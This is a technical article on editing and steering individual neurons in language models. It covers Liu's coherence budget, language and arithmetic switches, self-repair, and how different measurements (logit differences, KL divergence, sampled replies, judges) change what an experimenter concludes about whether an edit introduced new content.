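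These are the clearest cases of reweighting. The first formula contains only the old probabilities, and the second adds only word frequencies. Neither has a term for any particular topic, so this kind of change could not make a model write about horses in particular.

Edits that increase the divisor can still produce surprising words. Doubling the divisor turns odds of 10,000 to 1 into 100 to 1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the improbable ones can add up to a sizeable share of the samples, and some of them might count as new content under a probability threshold. But the edit doesn't select any particular one of them, and under greedy decoding the first token would be the same as before.

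### The indirect route

Unless the neuron is in the last layer, later attention and feed-forward blocks read the altered residual stream and may produce different outputs. Each of those outputs also directly affects the logits, and the neuron's list of tokens doesn't include these effects.

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that work partly by turning attention heads off. A head divides its attention among the positions up to the current one, and the shares sum to one. Many heads put most of their attention on the beginning of the text. For the median head in GPT2-medium, the output from that position is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other positions, so a head that attends only there is practically off. One neuron in layer 4 helps turn off a head in layer 5 this way. When the researchers removed the neuron's contribution from the head's input, the head attended less to the beginning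 and its output grew. When such a head turns on, its contribution depends on the prompt.

Arora and colleagues traced longer chains of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. For subject-verb agreement, they found that about 200 neurons were enough. With all the others fixed at their means, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb form. They then asked the chat version for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups:

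| Group | Neurons | Layers (numbered 0 to 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 |

They multiplied the activations in each group by factors between -4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. When they suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model answered with the capital of a different state. The most likely explanation is that later layers looked up the capital of whichever state the altered residual stream now represented. The Texas neurons' own lists of tokens seem unlikely to have supplied that answer.

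The neuron whose scaling switched most answers from the capital to the state is less clear evidence for the indirect route. It belongs to the "say a capital" group and is in layer 23, with eight layers after it. Scaling it may have stopped those layers from turning the state into its capital. But the same switch would occur if the neuron directly lowered the logits of capital cities and the state was already the runner-up. Measuring the direct effect alone would distinguish these explanations.

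### Self-repair

Later layers can also cancel part of a change. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though the replacement also deprives later layers of information. For replacements in the middle layers, later layers restored about 70% of the top token's lost logit. Sometimes another attention layer increased its contribution, and late feed-forward blocks that normally reduce the top token's logit reduced it less.

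Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same tendency on ordinary text when they replaced the output of single attention heads. In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing the head's output lowers the logit by only 0.2, so later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. In practice, the amount made up varied greatly between tokens, and replacing a head's output sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

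Part of the repair comes from individual neurons that counteract earlier components. Suppose one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, leaving a net increase of $0.3x$. Removing the first component also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Similarly, an edit that directly adds $x$ might raise the logit by only $0.3x$, and the list of direct effects would overstate the change more than threefold. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten neurons that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of tokens.

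Another part comes from the final normalisation, which makes no decision of any kind. Removing a component often makes the stream smaller, so the divisor falls and all the remaining logits grow. For a token with logit $z$ and a direct change of $D$, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z + \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

In a made-up example, a token has a logit of 20 and a direct change of -0.5. If the divisor falls enough to make $S/S'$ 1.02, the first term is +0.40 and the second is -0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.11. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. Because of results like this, they warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of putting the model into a state that never occurred in training.

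These percentages don't apply to single-neuron edits. A whole layer or head usually contributes far more than one neuron, and both studies mostly removed contributions, whereas Davies pushed neurons far up or down. Rushing and Nanda also tried one kind of push, adding a head's output back into the stream that head reads. Some heads then contributed less and others more, so later layers won't necessarily dampen an edit.

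### Content that the write direction does not name

The direct route can raise only tokens that rank high on the neuron's list, but it can still introduce new content. If "dog" is at the top of the list and the neuron's activation is increased enough, "dog" could become the most likely first token after a prompt that originally gave it a one-in-a-million probability, and the reply might go on about dogs. Someone who examined the weights could have predicted this kind of content.

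Only the indirect route could introduce content that isn't on the list. That content might come from the prompt, if the edit changes what attention heads copy, or from the weights of later layers, as it probably did when suppressing "Texas" led to another state's capital. The list can then be a poor guide to what an edit will do. Some neurons have almost no direct effect yet control a model's behaviour, and in Huang and Liu's number experiments, later layers changed an edit's effect on the digits.

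How often this produces new content has to be measured separately. Arora and colleagues traced their capital-city circuits back from the model's five highest logits, so their method finds neurons that support the leading candidates and would tend to miss routes to improbable ones. An experimenter who sees unexpected content after an edit can rerun the prompt with every later block frozen at its unedited output. If the content disappears, it depends on the indirect route through those blocks.

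## How strongly a neuron can be pushed before the text breaks down

Liu pushed one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B along its write direction while the model answered sums such as 3+4. The model kept adding under a weak push, multiplied under a stronger one, and its output broke down under the strongest. An experimenter who tried only one strength could have concluded that the neuron had no effect, that it controlled the operation, or that it only disrupted the output.

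### The dose and the budget

With $t$ for the dose, $a'-a$, the residual stream moves by $t\,v$. Whether a dose of 60 is large depends on the length of $v$ and on the length of the stream that it joins. Liu combines the two in a quantity he calls the coherence budget:

$$B = \frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The length of the write direction, $\lVert v\rVert$, comes from the weights, and Liu measures the length of the stream, $\lVert r\rVert$, once on ordinary text. At a dose of $B$, the neuron adds a vector as long as the stream. The ratio $g = t/B$ expresses a dose $t$ as a fraction of the budget $B$.

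Because of normalisation, what matters is how far the edit turns the stream towards $v$. Most write directions are almost perpendicular to the stream, so the old stream and the added vector form the two short sides of a right triangle. The alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the new stream and $v$, is then

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}$$

It is 0 when the stream is perpendicular to $v$ and approaches 1 as $v$ takes over.

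In this invented example, the stream has length 100 and the write direction has length 0.5, so the budget is 200. The last column shows how much of the original stream remains after normalising to length one.

| Dose | $g$ | Alignment | Original stream remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 300 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 600 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The same dose can affect neurons very differently, depending on the length of their write directions. A dose of 300 gives an alignment of 0.83 here, but it would give only 0.29 if the write direction had length 0.1, and 0.99 if it had length 2. The suitable dose may also depend on the model. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used steering vectors at strengths up to 5,000 on a Gemma model but only up to 500 on a Qwen model, whose activations were smaller at the chosen layer.

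Liu measured the alignment in six models, and it matched the formula to two decimal places. This mostly tests the geometry and doesn't show what text the model will produce. It confirms that write directions usually start out perpendicular to the stream, although a few neurons start with an alignment as high as 0.36 and need a corrected formula.

### The trigger and the ceiling

Liu describes behaviour with two thresholds on the alignment. The trigger is the alignment at which the behaviour flips, and the ceiling is the alignment at which the output collapses into repetition or scrambled text. A neuron can control the behaviour coherently only if its trigger is below its ceiling, in which case Liu calls the window open. He reports these values for the harmless cases:

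| Neuron | Model | Change | Trigger | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 25, neuron 347 | Qwen3-4B | English to Chinese | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Layer 19, neuron 13312 | Llama-3.1-8B | Addition to multiplication | 0.3–0.4 | 0.84 |
| Layer 16, neuron 2493 | Qwen3.5-2B | Addition to multiplication | 0.31 | 0.84 |

With the invented budget of 200, the first neuron's window would run from a trigger dose of about 68 to a ceiling of about 310. A dose of 60 would be just below that window, and a dose of 300 would be just inside it.

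Liu pushed 24 random neurons in each of six models until the text degenerated. In the five Qwen and Llama models, this took an average of 1.37 to 1.65 budgets, or an alignment of 0.81 to 0.86. Gemma-3-4B's text degenerated at only 0.31 budgets, an alignment of 0.30. Nearly all the length of Gemma's stream lies along a single dimension, so Liu thinks a vector much shorter than the whole stream can still overwhelm the dimensions used for most of the computation. He could reach an alignment of 0.30 only by adding to the stream directly. When he instead set the activations of four Gemma neurons, the alignment never exceeded 0.19, because the model normalises the feed-forward block's output.

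The trigger depends on the behaviour and the neuron. Liu compared the Qwen3-4B neuron and the Llama neuron in the table with ten random neurons each, drawn from the same layer and with similar budgets. Pushing the random neurons did not produce the target behaviour at any dose, and the models continued to write fluent English or add correctly.

A model's reply can change abruptly even when the probabilities change gradually. When Huang and Liu varied the dose behind the switch from 17 to 15, the reply was still 17 at 0.875 of the full dose and became 15 at the full dose. The probabilities of the two answers changed gradually throughout and crossed between those doses. Liu used greedy decoding, which hides such gradual changes, so an abrupt flip is compatible with ordinary reweighting.

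### Switching from English to Chinese

Pushing neuron 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B into its window made the model answer the English question "What is a computer?" in Chinese, saying that a computer is a tool that performs tasks. The switch worked on all twelve of Liu's prompts, while the unedited model never answered in Chinese. It still worked when he told the model to answer only in English.

At alignments from 0.30 to 0.70, the reply was in Chinese from the first token. At lower alignments, Chinese appeared later. At 0.20, it took 96 tokens to appear on half the prompts, and below about 0.18 it didn't appear at all. The lowest alignment found to trigger Chinese therefore depends partly on how much of the reply the experimenter reads.

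The four tests for new content give an incomplete answer. Liu reports the dose at which a Chinese token becomes the most likely first token (an alignment of about 0.25), but not the probability or rank of a Chinese first token before the edit. His twelve greedy replies can't supply these figures, and even twelve random samples without any Chinese would be compatible with a 22% probability of a Chinese first token.

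Liu ran a version of the opening-words test. The unedited model continued in Chinese on eleven of twelve prompts when he supplied a Chinese opening, and on none when he supplied its usual opening. The model also kept writing in Chinese on 83 to 100% of prompts after he stopped the edit partway through. So the edit mainly had to start the reply in Chinese, and the text already written could then keep the model writing in Chinese.

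We can't tell whether that start was new without measuring its baseline probability, though it may well have been when the prompt demanded English. The reply, at least, was still about computers.

In an earlier study, the method of intervention mattered a lot. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, found that zeroing fifty neurons they had linked to language choice in Qwen3-4B had no effect. But when they added a vector pointing from English words towards Chinese ones at layer 20, the model switched to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts. The switch appeared abruptly when the vector's strength reached about 30.

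The same vector had no effect from layer 24 onwards, yet neuron 347 works from layer 25. This may be because Liu and colleagues compared layers at a fixed strength of 50. The residual stream vector tends to be longer in later layers, so the same strength changes its direction less. The neuron also writes in a different direction from the vector they added, which might matter more.

### Switching from addition to multiplication

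Neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B can make the model continue "3 + 4 =" with "3 × 4 = 12". Liu counted a switch to multiplication only if the reply gave the exact product, so scoring didn't require a judge. The neuron still made the model multiply when the prompt began with worked examples of addition. Some replies began to break down at an alignment of about 0.75, and none gave the product at 0.90.

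Liu does report something close to a baseline probability here. He compared the log-probabilities of two fixed answers, one giving the product and one giving the sum. Without the edit, the difference was -3.5, which makes the product about 3% as likely as the sum. If the sum is the model's usual answer, the product was unlikely but not practically impossible, so it wouldn't count as new content at a threshold of 0.001. The product answers were also longer, which tends to lower their probability, so the 3% may understate how likely the model was to multiply.

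The edit raised the difference to at most about -0.4, so the product was still only two-thirds as likely as the sum. Yet when the model wrote freely, it gave the product once the alignment reached about 0.3. Liu concludes that the edit partly shifts the answer and the model's own text completes the flip. In the example, once the model has written "3 × 4 =", the natural next number is 12, with or without an edit. The flip may therefore depend mainly on whether the model writes the multiplication sign, but Liu doesn't report that sign's probability.

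When Liu stopped the edit, only 8 to 33% of prompts still gave the product. The language switch was much more persistent, perhaps because a Chinese opening constrains the following text more than a multiplication sign does. Liu doesn't report the opening-words test for this neuron, which would involve giving the unedited model the opening of a multiplication.

### First-token flips and later flips

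The language flip is visible in the first token, but the arithmetic flip appears later. At thirteen different doses, no reply showed the product within its first six tokens, and the product first appeared by the eighth. Larger doses didn't make it appear earlier.

Part of this delay comes from how the replies were scored. In a reply like "3 × 4 = 12", the product comes after the restated problem, however early the model selects multiplication. Liu acknowledges that his first-token measurement doesn't separate an effect that really develops during the reply from one it misses because the answer comes later. Someone who compared the product with the sum only at the first token would have dismissed this neuron.

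The model's own text can also strengthen a flip that is already visible at the first token. For the language neuron, the response to the dose grew as the edited model wrote more, but stayed flat when Liu supplied fixed text written without the edit.

The first token can also overstate a neuron's effect. Liu searched 57,344 Llama neurons for one that would turn a prose answer into JSON, a structured data format that typically opens with a brace. Many neurons strongly promoted an opening brace, and one made the model start with it on half the prompts, but none got it to produce valid JSON on more than a quarter of them.

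A third kind of neuron makes the model's replies follow a template. Pushing one neuron in Qwen3.5-2B to an alignment of about 0.6 made the model answer every simple sum by claiming that it was "mathematically impossible". This looks like a better candidate for new content than switching to multiplication, because a model that can add has little reason to produce this coherent falsehood. However, Liu measured how uniform the replies were, but not how likely this reply was before the edit.

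### Neurons that gradients miss

Researchers often use gradients to find influential neurons. A gradient measures how quickly some measure of behaviour, such as the difference between two logits, changes when an activation changes by a tiny amount. Liu found that this method misses some of the neurons that control behaviour. The language neuron ranked in the bottom few percent by gradient, and the Llama arithmetic neuron ranked last among 61 candidates.

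His explanation is that these neurons write in directions that hardly affect the relevant logits directly. Their influence depends on later layers responding to a larger push. If $M$ is the margin in favour of the new behaviour and $c$ is the alignment, then approximately

$$M(c) \approx M_0 + \alpha c + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta c^2$$

The gradient method measures only $\alpha$, so it misses effects that come from $\beta$. For example, if $M_0$ is -2, $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 50, the margin is -1.75 at an alignment of 0.1 but +0.25 at 0.3, so the behaviour flips. The method also gives higher scores to neurons with long write directions. These neurons have small budgets, so the text breaks down at lower doses.

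The formula shows how a gradient can miss a neuron, but Liu couldn't use it to predict triggers. When he scanned 200 neurons on two Qwen models, those with the largest $\beta$ didn't control arithmetic.

The finding also has clear exceptions. Huang and Liu's number neuron ranked first by gradient but only 31st by a score based on forward passes, so they would have missed it without the gradient. Even a small edit to this neuron shifts the odds between 17 and 15, and a gradient can detect such a shift. In the comparison by Liu, Li and Wu, gradient methods did worse on Qwen3-4B but better on two Llama models. Liu limits his claim to next-token gradients, and even there it seems to hold only for particular neurons.

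### How well Liu can predict the window

As Liu admits, the rule that control requires a trigger below the ceiling is almost true by definition. It becomes informative if someone can predict both values before pushing the neuron.

Liu predicted the ceilings for fifteen neurons that he had not used to develop the rule, in five models. His predictions were off by 0.14 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.23. In the first 80% of layers, the average error was about 0.07. An error of 0.14 can change the dose considerably. In the invented example, a ceiling of 0.84 corresponds to a dose of about 310, and a ceiling of 0.70 to a dose of 196.

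Liu also predicted whether each window would be open, and was right for eleven of the fifteen. Always guessing "open" would have been right for ten, so this is practically no evidence of predictive skill, and Liu puts more weight on the ceiling errors. His predictions were weaker for the triggers. Where he predicted 0.45 and found a trigger, the measured values ranged from 0.22 to 0.70.

Liu reports that no neuron contradicted the rule. But he had decided beforehand to count a neuron with no response at any coherent dose as having a closed window, not as a counterexample, which makes the rule hard to refute. All fifteen neurons concerned refusal, a behaviour that single neurons could change in some models but not in others, so the test gives no direct evidence about whether the rule predicts language or arithmetic switches.

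The budget is still a useful unit for measuring how strongly a neuron is pushed, even if the predictions are rough. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) independently adopted a similar unit for steering along learned directions, stating strengths relative to the typical size of activations. A strength of 0.4 was a good compromise between interesting behaviour and coherence. If the two units are comparable, 0.4 corresponds to an alignment of about 0.37, slightly above Liu's trigger values for language and arithmetic.

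### Mistaking collapse for new content

Collapsed text can be mistaken for a success. A detector that counts Chinese characters will classify the same few characters repeated a hundred times as Chinese text, and the language neuron produces this kind of output near the ceiling. Such repetition also passes any probability threshold for new content, as scrambled text does.

Some collapsed text is easy to recognise. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) quotes a reply from a heavily steered model that includes "it just just just just even right it just isn just a". Liu detects such text by checking whether the ratio of different adjacent word pairs to all adjacent pairs is below 0.30. The phrase "it just" repeated four times has seven pairs but only two different ones, a ratio of 0.29.

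This check fails on Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so Liu uses the proportion of distinct characters instead. He avoids relying on the entropy of the next token, because it is low for repetition and high for scrambled text, with normal writing in between.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) rejects a reply if it meets any of three conditions:

- It has fewer than five tokens.
- It repeats one token more than 15 times in a row.
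- Its tokens have an average log-probability below -5 under the unsteered model.

The first condition would reject good short answers such as "15" or "Simba". New content can pass the third condition, even though it is improbable under the unedited model, because a fluent reply on an unexpected topic usually has only a few very improbable tokens. If one token in a forty-token reply has a probability of one in a billion and the others average a log-probability of -1, the overall average is about -1.5, and the reply passes. Scrambled text fails because nearly all its tokens are improbable. Repetitive text can pass because it soon becomes predictable, so the second condition is still necessary.

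None of these checks detects fluent text that no longer addresses the question. Liu saw this at large doses in Qwen models, where replies turned into well-formed boilerplate, and he added a judgement of whether the reply addressed the request. When an experiment tests for new content, though, an off-topic reply, such as one about horses to a question about the weather, might be what the experimenter is looking for, so it should be counted separately from collapse.

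Steering can also make answers wrong before it makes the text unreadable. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steered replies with the lowest coherence ratings were correct 30 to 35% of the time, compared with 70 to 90% for those with the highest. Coherence and correctness had a correlation of only about 0.3 across individual replies, so a coherent reply could still be wrong. Liu's exact-match score for the arithmetic neuron catches such errors because it counts a reply only if the multiplication is right.

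## How the choice of measurement changes the result

Two experimenters can make the same edit and reach opposite conclusions because they measure its effect with different quantities, called readouts. Suppose someone asks a model "Tea or coffee?" and the probabilities for its first token are 0.60 for "tea", 0.3999 for "coffee" and 0.0001 for "horses". The table compares two invented edits. Edit A lowers the logit of "coffee" by 2 nats. Edit B does the same and also raises the logit of "horses" by 10 nats.

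| Readout | Unedited | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of "tea" against "coffee" (nats) | +0.41 | +2.41 | +2.41 |
| "Tea" as a share of the two answers | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Probability of "tea" | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Probability of "coffee" | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Probability of "horses" | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.77 |
| KL divergence from the unedited model (nats) | 0 | 0.26 | 6.62 |
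| Most likely token | "tea" | "tea" | "horses" |

The first two rows are the same for both edits, so an experimenter who measured only those would report a stronger preference for tea in each case. They would miss that edit B makes both answers less likely and that the model now usually says "horses".

### The logit difference between two tokens

The logit difference between two tokens takes one forward pass to compute and changes smoothly, so it can show effects far too small to alter the reply. But it covers only those two tokens, so it can't detect new content of any size unless the experimenter guessed the new token in advance and included it in the pair.

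A change in the margin between two tokens also doesn't show which token moved. Yavuz measured each token's logit separately in his riddle experiments, where the rival to the correct answer was an intermediate step such as "Simba". Patching twelve neurons raised the rival's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the correct answer's by 3.7. Zeroing a different set of twelve raised the rival's by 2.7 and lowered the correct answer's by 5.4. The medians add up to a fall in the margin of about 8 in both cases, but the drop in the correct answer's logit accounts for about half of the first fall and two-thirds of the second.

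One of his riddles was to name the country where the painter of the Mona Lisa was born. When he zeroed the neurons, Qwen3-1.7B answered "France". The margin could not have shown this because it compared only "Italy" with "Leonardo". Since a margin measures only the difference between two answers, Huang and Liu's edit could also favour 17 over 23 while making 17 less likely.

An informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, posted on an online forum, shows how much the interpretation depends on the measurement. The prompt was "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the experimenter patched in activations from the same sentence about San Francisco. Sacramento's logit rose by 5.7, and its logit gap to Austin shrank from 6.15 to 0.43. In the full distribution, Sacramento rose from about 76th place, with a probability of 0.07%, to just behind Austin, with 15.4%. Sacramento counts as new content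 if the cutoff for the starting probability is 0.001, but not if it is 0.0005. Applying either cutoff requires Sacramento's baseline probability, which the logit difference alone doesn't provide.

According to the post's summary, neuron 270 in layer 19 (L19.270) accounts for the whole shift. But the detailed account describes patching selected neurons in that layer at several positions, and L19.270 contributed an estimated 70 to 80% of the predicted effect.

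The experimenter then tested neuron 3428 in layer 18 on the Dallas prompt. Small increases in its activation raised the logit of "Austin" relative to "the" by about 0.1 to 0.15, which the post describes as "content selection". A shift of 0.15 nat multiplies the odds by 1.16, enough to turn an even choice into 54 to 46. "Austin" was already the model's top answer, so this is a slight reweighting towards a city name and away from a function word. The description also depends on which token "Austin" is compared with. Zeroing the neuron reduced Austin's lead over "Dallas" but increased its lead over "Sacramento".

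### Probability over the whole vocabulary

With the full first-token distribution, an experimenter can find new content without guessing what it will be, by listing every token that rose from below the threshold to above it. In the tea example, "horses" would be at the top of that list.

A first-token measure misses content that appears later in the reply. It also splits the probability of a single answer when the vocabulary has separate tokens for, say, "2" and "2" with a space in front. Experimenters should report log-probabilities as well as probabilities, because a rise from one in a billion to one in a million is invisible on a graph of probabilities.

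A fall in one token's probability is also ambiguous. Under edit B, the probability of "tea" drops to 0.21 even though its logit doesn't change, because most of the probability shifts to "horses".

### Probability over a few allowed answers

When an experimenter cares about only a few answers, dividing each answer's probability by the total for those answers gives a cleaner measure of preference among them. Huang and Liu do this for the thirty permitted integers. Their score counts only replies written in digits, so it leaves out "seventeen". It also includes a 17 followed by a decimal point, even if the model would have gone on to write 17.5.

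The calculation discards whatever falls outside the list, including new content, and a longer list doesn't solve the problem. If an edit moved 99% of the probability from numbers to horses but left the numbers' relative probabilities unchanged, all thirty scores would stay the same.

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, report how far the two kinds of probability can diverge. They had Gemma-2-9B-it play a game in which choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. Some prompts said that choosing 3 would also bring pain, and others said that choosing 2 would also bring pleasure. They subtracted the average activation on the pain prompts from the average on the pleasure prompts to get a direction, then added that direction to the model's activations at strengths from -200 to 200. They measured how the strength correlated with the probability of "2" over the whole vocabulary,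 and with that probability as a share of the combined probability of "2" and "3".

| Where they added the direction | Correlation with share of the pair | Correlation with full probability |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 0.938 | 0.198 |
| Attention head 2, layer 14 | 0.877 | -0.228 |
| Attention head 3, layer 14 | 0.620 | 0.294 |
| All heads, layer 14 | 0.693 | -0.149 |

These edits changed attention heads or the whole residual stream, not single neurons, but the lesson about readouts carries over. Judged by the share, steering head 2 reliably made the model favour 2 over 3. Judged by the full probability, it didn't make the model more likely to say 2. (With 38 measurements, -0.228 is too weak to distinguish from zero, so it isn't good evidence that "2" became less likely either.)

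Bianco and Shiller conclude that steering mainly moved probability between 2 and 3, so they prefer the share. But if probability had moved only between those two answers, their combined probability would have stayed constant and both correlations for head 2 would have had the same sign. The signs differ, so the combined probability must have changed with steering strength. The missing probability could have gone to 1, which was also a permitted answer, to another spelling of a digit, or to something that isn't a digit. The correlations can't distinguish these possibilities, but reporting the combined probability at each strength would have helped narrow them down.

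Renormalising also doesn't predict what the model would do if the other options were unavailable. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested this on lists with more than one correct option by removing the option with the highest probability. The next correct option's probability after the removal differed from its renormalised probability by 0.01 to 0.13 on average, depending on the model and dataset. A 0.05 shift in a renormalised share from an edit is within that range, so it may be a poor guide to how the model would choose from a shorter list.

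### KL divergence

The KL divergence includes every token, so it differs between edits A and B. Only its individual terms show which token causes the difference. Under edit B, "horses" contributes +6.90 nats, and the other two tokens together contribute -0.28. Listing the largest terms takes almost no extra work.

The divergence between the two models depends on their order. The divergence of the edited model from the unedited one is sensitive to replies that were previously improbable. The reverse divergence is much less sensitive to them because it averages over the unedited model's replies. For the earlier edit that raised a one-in-a-billion reply to 1%, the first divergence is 0.15 nat and the reverse is 0.01 nat.

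Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, combine this measure with two others. They look for factors by which to multiply a model's activation vectors so that, after "Rome is in", it changes its preference between "Italy" and "France". They judge an intervention by three criteria:

- **Effectiveness:** it makes the model prefer either answer on demand, measured by the logit difference.
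- **Faithfulness:** it leaves unrelated tokens alone, measured by the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models.
- **Minimality:** it changes activations in few places, measured by how many of the learned factors matter.

Edit B would do well on a test of whether the model prefers "tea" to "coffee", but its faithfulness would be terrible, so using both measures reveals what the logit difference misses. But the faithfulness formula is stricter than its purpose requires, because it also covers the answer tokens. Turning a 90:10 preference into 10:90 gives a divergence of 1.76 nats even if no other token's probability changes. To check whether an edit changed the probabilities of other tokens, an experimenter also needs their total probability.

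The criteria can also conflict. Stoehr and colleagues found that interventions that were highly effective on the training prompts tended to be less faithful on new ones. In small GPT-2 models, scaling was about as effective and faithful as adding learned vectors but needed far fewer numbers (912 instead of 1,459,200 for one 19-token prompt in GPT2-XL). Minimality measures only the size of the edit. Overwriting one neuron is about as minimal as an edit can be, but it could still fill the reply with mentions of horses.

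### The most likely token

When the top token changes, so does the first token of a greedy reply, which makes this measurement easy to understand and check. It can reveal new content if the experimenter also looks up the new top token's baseline probability. Without that probability, a changed top token could mean that the odds of the old token against the new one moved from 51:49 to 49:51, or from 10,000:1 to 1:2.

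Checking only whether the top token changes can miss large effects and exaggerate small ones. An edit could raise an off-topic first token from almost 0% to 40% without making it the top token, while a tiny edit can change the top token if two candidates are nearly tied. Yavuz reports that groups of neurons with no member in common could each flip the answer in 13 of 15 cases when the original margin was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 when it was larger. He chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the exact contrast is exploratory. Regardless of the cut-off, whether the answer flips depends on the original margin as well as the strength of the neurons.

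Rounding can create flips or hide them. Many experimenters run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. Logits of 20.01 and 20.05 both become 20, and greedy decoding then breaks the tie by an arbitrary rule, such as the tokens' order in the vocabulary. Yavuz found exact ties so often in this format that he stopped counting them as flips. That change alone reduced the number of Qwen3-1.7B riddles with non-overlapping sufficient groups from four to three. When he repeated the measurements with a different batch size, which should make no difference, the largest change was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model. For his capital-city questions he switched to 32-bit numbers, because bfloat16 was too coarse to measure the effects of single neurons.

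Most of the margins that Bianco and Shiller report are multiples of 1/16, so they also appear to be rounded. If they are, the number format may partly explain why the paper found no effect from weak steering, and the effects of 0.063 reported for single heads are only one rounding step.

### First tokens and written answers

Chat models can write an answer that differs from the one their first-token probabilities favour. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six chat models 414 multiple-choice opinion questions, shuffling the options ten times. They compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its written reply. The two differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, and so did replies that opened with words such as "Sure" and then gave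 a letter other than the one with the highest first-token probability.

Telling the models to start with an answer letter usually reduced the disagreement between their first tokens and their written answers, but didn't remove it. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers were generally more accurate than first tokens. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% when graded on its written answers and 34.9% when graded on its first tokens.

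These models are old, and the disagreement shrank as the Llama 2 models got larger, so the percentages can't be used to estimate it in current systems. The studies show that the most likely option letter isn't always the answer the model writes. An edit could therefore reorder the letters without changing the written answer, or the reverse, though none of the studies edited activations to test this.

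Supplying the opening words, such as "The number is", reduces this mismatch, but the model may never have written those words itself. The prefix rules out refusals, preambles and most changes of subject. After "The number is", even an edit that strongly promotes talk of horses may only affect which number comes next. A fixed prefix therefore works for measuring preferences among numbers but is poorly suited to finding new content.

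Even an example of the answer format can have a large effect. When Wang, Ma and colleagues gave the largest Llama 2 model a dummy question with "Answer: C", C had the highest first-token probability on about 85% of the real questions, compared with 32.1% when they only told the model to start its answer with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

Letting each model write its own preamble avoids imposing words on it, but the edited and unedited models may then write different preambles, which could cause a difference in their answers. Running the test with both self-written and fixed preambles shows whether the result depends on the preamble.

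### Sampled replies

Counting replies is the most direct measure of what readers would see, and it can detect new content anywhere in the text, but it takes many replies to measure small differences precisely. Distinguishing a rate of 40% from one of 45% takes about 1,500 replies from each model, whereas one forward pass through each model would give the exact difference in a first token's probability.

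Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so it gives the same reply each time a prompt is repeated. It misses a reply that the edited model would give in 30% of samples if another reply is more likely at each token. It can also exaggerate an effect, since an answer with 51% of the probability appears every time.

A token can become much more likely without ever appearing in the text. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) showed this on Qwen3.5-0.8B by editing a recurrent cache rather than overwriting a neuron. The cache is a matrix that some of the model's layers update at each token and read from later. Young computed which addition to the matrix should raise a chosen token's logit, wrote it into the cache at three consecutive positions, and had the model generate 20 tokens greedily. Each addition was three times as large as the model's own update.

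The median gain in log-probability at the first step was 1.27 nats, which multiplies a probability by about 3.6. The effect on the text depended on where the token started:

| Initial rank of the chosen token | Appears without the edit | Appears with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 33.3% | 100% |
| 10,000 or lower | 0% | 0% |

The lower-ranked tokens didn't fit the context. Their median rise in rank was between 4,039 and 17,526 places in the three groups Young tested, but they never appeared in the output. Someone who measured only rank or log-probability would have called these edits successful.

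In the first row, tokens ranked outside the top hundred at the first position still appeared somewhere in a third of the unedited replies. A low rank at the first position is therefore weak evidence that a word would be new to the reply, since a word that is an unlikely opening may be quite ordinary ten words later. The 100% in that row is also less certain than it looks, because the 300 trials reuse 30 prompts. Across all the groups, the chosen token appeared in 25.0% of replies at three times the normal update, but in only 16.7% at six times.

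### A judge's rating of the full text

A word search may be enough to count replies that mention horses. For broader categories, such as "the reply changes the subject", experimenters ask people or another language model to judge each reply. Such judgments are the only measurement described here that can recognise new content by its meaning. Rating only the edited model's replies doesn't show how likely the content was before the edit, so the judge also has to rate the unedited model's replies, preferably without knowing which model wrote each one.

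The result is only as good as the judge. Wang, Ma and colleagues needed to identify which option a written reply had chosen, a fairly simple task, and compared several methods with human labels:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B without examples | 35% |
| Matching text strings | 55% |
| Mistral 7B with four examples | 72% |
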